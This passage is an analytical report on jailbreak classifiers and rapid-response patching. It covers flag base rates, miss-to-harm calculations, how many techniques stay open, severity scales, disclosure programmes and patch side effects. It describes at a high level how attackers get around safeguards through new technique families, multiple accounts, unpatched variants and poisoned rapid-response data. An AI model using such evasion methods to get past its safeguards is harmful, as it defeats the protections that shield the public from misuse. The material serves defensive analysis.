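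A developer can still have good reasons to expect a low m_unknown. For example, the classifier may have done well on whole technique families that were absent from its training data. But that expectation assumes future families will resemble the tested ones, and a confidence interval doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

### How many flags are correct?

Harmful requests are rare, so even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the exchanges it flags. Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. That last figure equals the share of real traffic that the final system of Cunningham and colleagues refused. In 100 million exchanges:

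| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanges | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | about 50,000 | about 50,990 |
| Passed | 10 | about 99,949,000 | about 99,949,010 |

Only 990 of the 50,990 flags are correct, or about 2%. Catching the ten harmful exchanges the classifier misses would hardly change this share, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.005% would raise it to about 17%. The share also depends on how much traffic is harmful. If harmful exchanges became a hundred times as common, at 1 in 1,000, about 66% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

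The classifier can still be useful even if few of its flags are correct, because a flagged exchange is about 2,000 times as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen one. Blocking 50,000 harmless exchanges out of 100 million may be acceptable if it also stops 990 harmful ones. But banning users over a single flag would be unfair, and reviewers would have to read about 50 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

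False alarms can also hide a failure. If all the attackers switched to a technique that the classifier blocks only 10% of the time, it would flag 100 harmful exchanges instead of 990, and total flags would fall from about 50,990 to 50,100, a drop of less than 2%. Ordinary changes in traffic could easily be larger. A developer that tracked only the number of flags probably wouldn't notice that the classifier had almost stopped working against these attackers.

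Looking at several exchanges from the same account helps identify attackers. Suppose that 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker and sends only harmful requests, while the others send only harmless ones. If the classifier's errors were independent, about 98% of accounts flagged in two out of two exchanges would belong to attackers. In practice, errors cluster within accounts because, for example, a security researcher's work can set off false alarms day after day. Repeated flags are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if errors were independent.

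### Which misses do damage?

A miss contributes to harm only if the model then gives a complete and useful answer that the attacker couldn't easily have got elsewhere. Suppose the model answers 40% of the 10,000 missed requests in the earlier example, half of those answers are complete and correct, and 5% of the correct ones offer something unavailable elsewhere. Then 100 answers make an attacker more capable. These percentages are invented, but changing any of them affects the result as much as changing the miss rate by the same proportion. If 50% of the correct answers were unavailable elsewhere, the total would be 1,000.

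The percentages also vary with the model and the field. As models improve, they give more answers that weaker tools can't match, so the same miss rate becomes more dangerous.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks uses four criteria, which affect different parts of the calculation:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models. It sets the weight of each successful answer.
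- **Breadth** is the number of distinct offensive tasks that the technique works for, so it affects how many harmful goals attackers can pursue with it.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that needs many retries and skilled prompting scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone can obtain the technique. It affects how many people will use it, and so N.

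The same number of harmful answers can matter in different ways. Some harms add up, as when criminals use a model to write fraudulent messages. Halving the number of useful answers then roughly halves the damage. For other harms, one success can be a disaster. Jones and colleagues focus on the chance of at least one failure for this reason. If λ is the expected number of successes that would each cause a disaster, and they occur independently, the chance of at least one is

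1 − e^(−λ)

If the expected number of disastrous successes, λ, is 0.02, the chance of at least one is about 2%, and halving the classifier's miss rate lowers it to about 1%. If λ is 10, the chance is 99.995%. Halving the miss rate lowers that to 99.3%, and a tenfold improvement lowers it to 63%. For this kind of harm, a better classifier gives a developer little protection until λ is below about one.

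A harm that requires many useful answers gives the developer more chances to intervene. Suppose that a developer closes an account after its third blocked attempt, and that attempts are independent. This is how often an attacker would get one answer, or ten, before losing the account:

| Miss rate for the attacker's technique | At least one answer | At least ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% | about 6 in a trillion |
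| 60% | 94% | 8% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 98% |

At a 5% miss rate, an attacker with one account has a reasonable chance of getting one answer and almost no chance of getting ten. But attackers can open new accounts and keep the answers they already have. They would need about 63 accounts on average to collect ten answers, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get. If the classifier misses a technique 95% of the time, one account is usually enough, so the extra protection against long projects largely disappears.

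## Can patching each technique as it is reported keep up?

Nobody has built a safeguard that stops every jailbreak, so some researchers propose finding new jailbreaks quickly and blocking each one before it does much harm. Peng and colleagues call this rapid response. They note that attackers have publicly broken leading defences within hours of release, and that a decade of work on protecting image classifiers has made little progress. Anthropic also thinks full robustness is probably impossible, and aims to find and fix major jailbreaks before malicious people use them.

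Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites another argument for this approach: a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Like the other impossibility proofs, this one doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find.

Peng and colleagues set four conditions for rapid response to work. The developer has to find new jailbreaks early, fix them fast and use a method that also stops variants. Any jailbreak that succeeds before the fix has to do little damage, which depends mostly on what attackers are trying to do.

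### Who finds the jailbreaks?

Many developers make it hard for outsiders to report a jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence that a universal jailbreak produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

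Anthropic's own channels for reporting jailbreaks differ by subject. Its bug bounty for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons pays researchers, but they must first be accepted and sign an agreement not to discuss their findings, even after a fix. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and lets researchers publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, but it doesn't pay. A researcher might therefore sell a valuable cyber jailbreak elsewhere, or refuse to sign the agreement required to report a biological one. Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves and so have a stake in this, but they quote the programmes' own rules on secrecy.

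Developers can also learn about jailbreaks from the accounts they ban. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already breached. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

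The study shows that monitoring catches a lot of misuse, but not how much monitoring misses, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. The rise in risk could also partly reflect better detection of serious attackers. A ban usually comes after the attacker has already received some answers, so it helps more against the next attack than against the one that led to it.

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, told US lawmakers in June 2026 that it had set up a way for its members to share information about threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much they use it.

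Peng and colleagues expect monitoring to work best when most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users. These conditions seem more likely to hold in cybersecurity, where many professionals run into the classifiers during ordinary work. Far fewer people have a legitimate reason to probe a biology classifier, and a dangerous user may send few requests. It would help if attackers usually tried a new jailbreak on something trivial first, because the developer could then notice it before the attackers used it for anything serious.

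### How many techniques are open at once?

Suppose that two working techniques appear each month and that each stays open for five days before the developer closes it. If r is the number of new techniques per day and d is the number of days each stays open, the average number open at any time is

r × d = (2/30) × 5 ≈ 0.33

If techniques appear at random and independently, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that at least one is open is

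1 − e^(−rd) = 1 − e^(−0.33) ≈ 28%

Here are the results for other patch times, with a final column for a model that attackers break ten times as often:

| Days each technique stays open | Average number open (2 a month) | At least one open (2 a month) | At least one open (20 a month) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 1.2 | 70% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 28% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 0.17 | 15% | 81% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 6% | 49% |

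Halving the patch time always halves the average number of unpatched techniques. When two new techniques appear each month, it also nearly halves the share of time when an attacker has at least one that works. When 20 appear each month, that share falls only from 96% to 81%, so a developer facing that many would gain more from a better classifier than from faster patches.

Real rates probably differ that much between models, since the four that FAR.AI tested varied so widely. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that security depends greatly on the weakest capable models that attackers can reach. If one developer patches within a day, attackers may just switch to a competitor's model.

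There is little public evidence about d. Anthropic announced its new Fable 5 classifier 18 days after the export controls took effect, but that period included a review with the government, and the model was offline throughout. The government may have wanted a much faster fix. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, reports that officials acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access.

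The count of days also starts when an attacker could first use the technique, which may be well before anyone reports it. If three of the five days pass before the report and the fix takes the other two, halving the time for the fix leaves the technique open for four days. At least one technique is then open 23% of the time, instead of the 15% in the table.

Patches that don't generalise have the effect of raising r. Suppose attackers find a working variant after half of all patches. The two original techniques each month then lead to one variant on average, which leads to half a variant, and so on, for a total of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 techniques a month. If each patch takes five days, at least one technique is open 49% of the time. In RapidResponseBench, training on one example blocked most altered versions, but attackers who can write many versions need only one that works. Peng and colleagues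 warn that attackers who know how a developer generates its patches may design techniques to get around that process.

The biggest gap in this calculation is that it leaves out techniques nobody reports. Suppose one such technique appears every two months and stays open for six months, until a new model happens to close it. On average, three of these would be open at any time, nine times as many as the reported ones. Halving the patch time for reported techniques would then only lower the chance that at least one technique of either kind is open from 96.4% to 95.8%.

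Unreported techniques may do less damage than this suggests, because a technique that only a few people know gets less use, and it becomes easier to detect as more people use it. But a group can share a technique among its members and still keep it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

### Is the harm slower than the patch?

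Peng and colleagues doubt that rapid response is enough when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. It works better when an attacker needs the jailbroken model's help over a long period, because a patch can interrupt the work.

Biological misuse partly meets this condition. A successful attack could be catastrophic, but someone without expertise would probably need months of help, and most failures would do no damage by themselves. Cyber misuse is more mixed. A stolen password or a fraudulent message usually does limited damage, but an attacker can get a working exploit in one session and keep using it after the developer patches the jailbreak. Attacks on software can also take hours, much less than any patch time in the table.

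Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to quantify this reasoning in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs concerns misuse by a novice with less than $30,000, and several of its steps refer to making a pathogen. Their hypothetical developer bans accounts, checks identities, pays for jailbreaks (including on black markets, if a novice could afford them) and retrains its models on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

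Skilled testers first measure how long it takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The researchers then estimate yearly risk as

risk = n × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here n is the expected number of attempts a year, H is the harm from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The developer calculates this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

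Safeguards reduce the risk by using up the attacker's time. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, x answers take x/Q days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes a further E(x) days, then

p_guarded(x/Q + E(x)) = p_unguarded(x/Q)

The attacker has the same chance of success but reaches it later, and some people will have given up by then.

Faster patching increases E(x), because the attacker has to keep finding new techniques. Suppose someone needs 90 answers, can use three a day, and takes four days to find each working technique, during which the project stops. These are invented numbers:

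| The developer closes each technique after | Techniques needed | Days spent searching | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1 | 4 | 34 |
| 5 days of use | 6 | 24 | 54 |
| 1 day of use | 30 | 120 | 150 |

This benefit disappears if the attacker can ask all 90 questions on the first day and work through the answers later. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can benefit from at most a fixed number of answers a day, three in their example. This is plausible for laboratory work, where the next question often depends on the last experiment's result, but much less so for software, where an attacker can test code within minutes and ask the next question straight away.

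The researchers also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak that stopped all the safeguards from working. Risk rose as people got further with their projects, and it crossed the threshold after three months. The developer had promised to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, so it had time to act. But the three-month figure depends on example values for the model's inputs, and the researchers call the one-month limit arbitrary. They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem.

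Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

### Deciding what to patch first

A developer that receives many reports has to decide which are urgent. Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) in July 2026 partly for this purpose. Testers score a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, and add up the scores to get a level:

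| Level | Name |
| --- | --- |
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Adding scores fits this if each extra point multiplies the danger by about the same amount. For instance, if one point triples the danger, two points multiply it by nine.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a prompt that only produces a harmless example found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

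The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It can raise the level if a jailbreak produces a single very dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. It can also do so if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak's severity, and it is setting up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock.

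A technique can get a discoverability score of zero because it takes months of specialist work to find, or because a trusted person reported it and kept it confidential. Someone else could still find a technique that was kept confidential, so an easy jailbreak could get too low a score.

The scale also measures a technique's current effects and leaves out what the technique reveals about the classifier. A minor jailbreak from an unfamiliar family could be the first sign of a gap that more serious attacks can use. Anthropic could raise the jailbreak's level for this reason, since its list of reasons for doing so isn't exhaustive, but a developer that patched strictly in order of score would fix it late.

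Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak scale will need to consider where the model is in use, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that can act on a company's systems by itself than on a customer service chatbot. It draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal patching deadlines on that score.

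Critics also object to who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but say developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* complains that Anthropic is trying to write rules for the whole industry, though it agrees the June jailbreak was minor at most.

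In November the Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's scale. It has almost the same four components, two for severity and two for likelihood, each scored from 0 to 3. The capability gain score limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the overall rating, so a well-known, easy jailbreak that gives attackers little should not get a high rating.

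The framework could make ratings more consistent, and Kumari writes in *Explained* that it aims to provide a common method for measuring severity. The framework doesn't settle the objection about independence, because developers fund and run the Forum. Version 1.0 is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

### What the patches cost

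Each patch can block some harmless requests, as Anthropic's did with routine coding and debugging requests. Suppose a developer adds a separate detector for each of 24 techniques in a year, and each detector wrongly blocks 0.02% of harmless requests. Together they would block up to 0.48% of harmless requests, reaching that total if their mistakes don't overlap. That is nearly ten times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's final research system refused.

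If the developer retrains one classifier instead of adding a new one for each technique, false positives don't simply add up. The developer can raise the classifier's threshold to keep false positives steady, but it may then miss attacks it used to block. Patches for cyber misuse are likely to block more legitimate requests than other patches, because attackers and programmers ask for much of the same work.

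A patch can also make the classifier worse at stopping older attacks. This happened when Tehabsim and colleagues gave a detector examples of a new family of attacks. Attackers may already know the older techniques, so it is sensible to retest the classifier against them after each patch, much as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Developers don't appear to have published block rates for old techniques before and after each patch, so it is hard to say how often patches weaken production classifiers against older attacks.

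*Rapid Poison*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that attackers can cause both false alarms and misses by corrupting the training examples used for rapid response.

### How far does the comparison with software go?

Software companies also patch flaws one at a time. They have never run out of flaws to patch, but the strategy works well enough for people to rely on software, which is the best argument for trying it with jailbreaks. Patching is easier in one respect for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because it can update the classifier for every user at once, while software customers often take months to install a patch. A developer that has released a model's weights publicly loses this advantage, because it can't force people to run a new classifier alongside their copies.

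Programmers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and fix it for every input that reaches those lines. For some kinds of flaw, they can also keep a user's data strictly separate from the program's commands. But jailbreaks use ordinary language, which has no such boundary between legitimate requests and manipulation. Retraining a classifier changes its scores on a range of requests, and developers can only estimate from test samples how much of the technique it now stops. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

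Publishing details after a fix is also riskier for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Since 1988, a US coordination centre called CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, told the affected companies and published details once the companies had fixes. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and its description may help people write variants that the patch doesn't stop. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body tell all affected developers at the same time and publish how long each takes to fix a jailbreak. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but developers don't have to take part.
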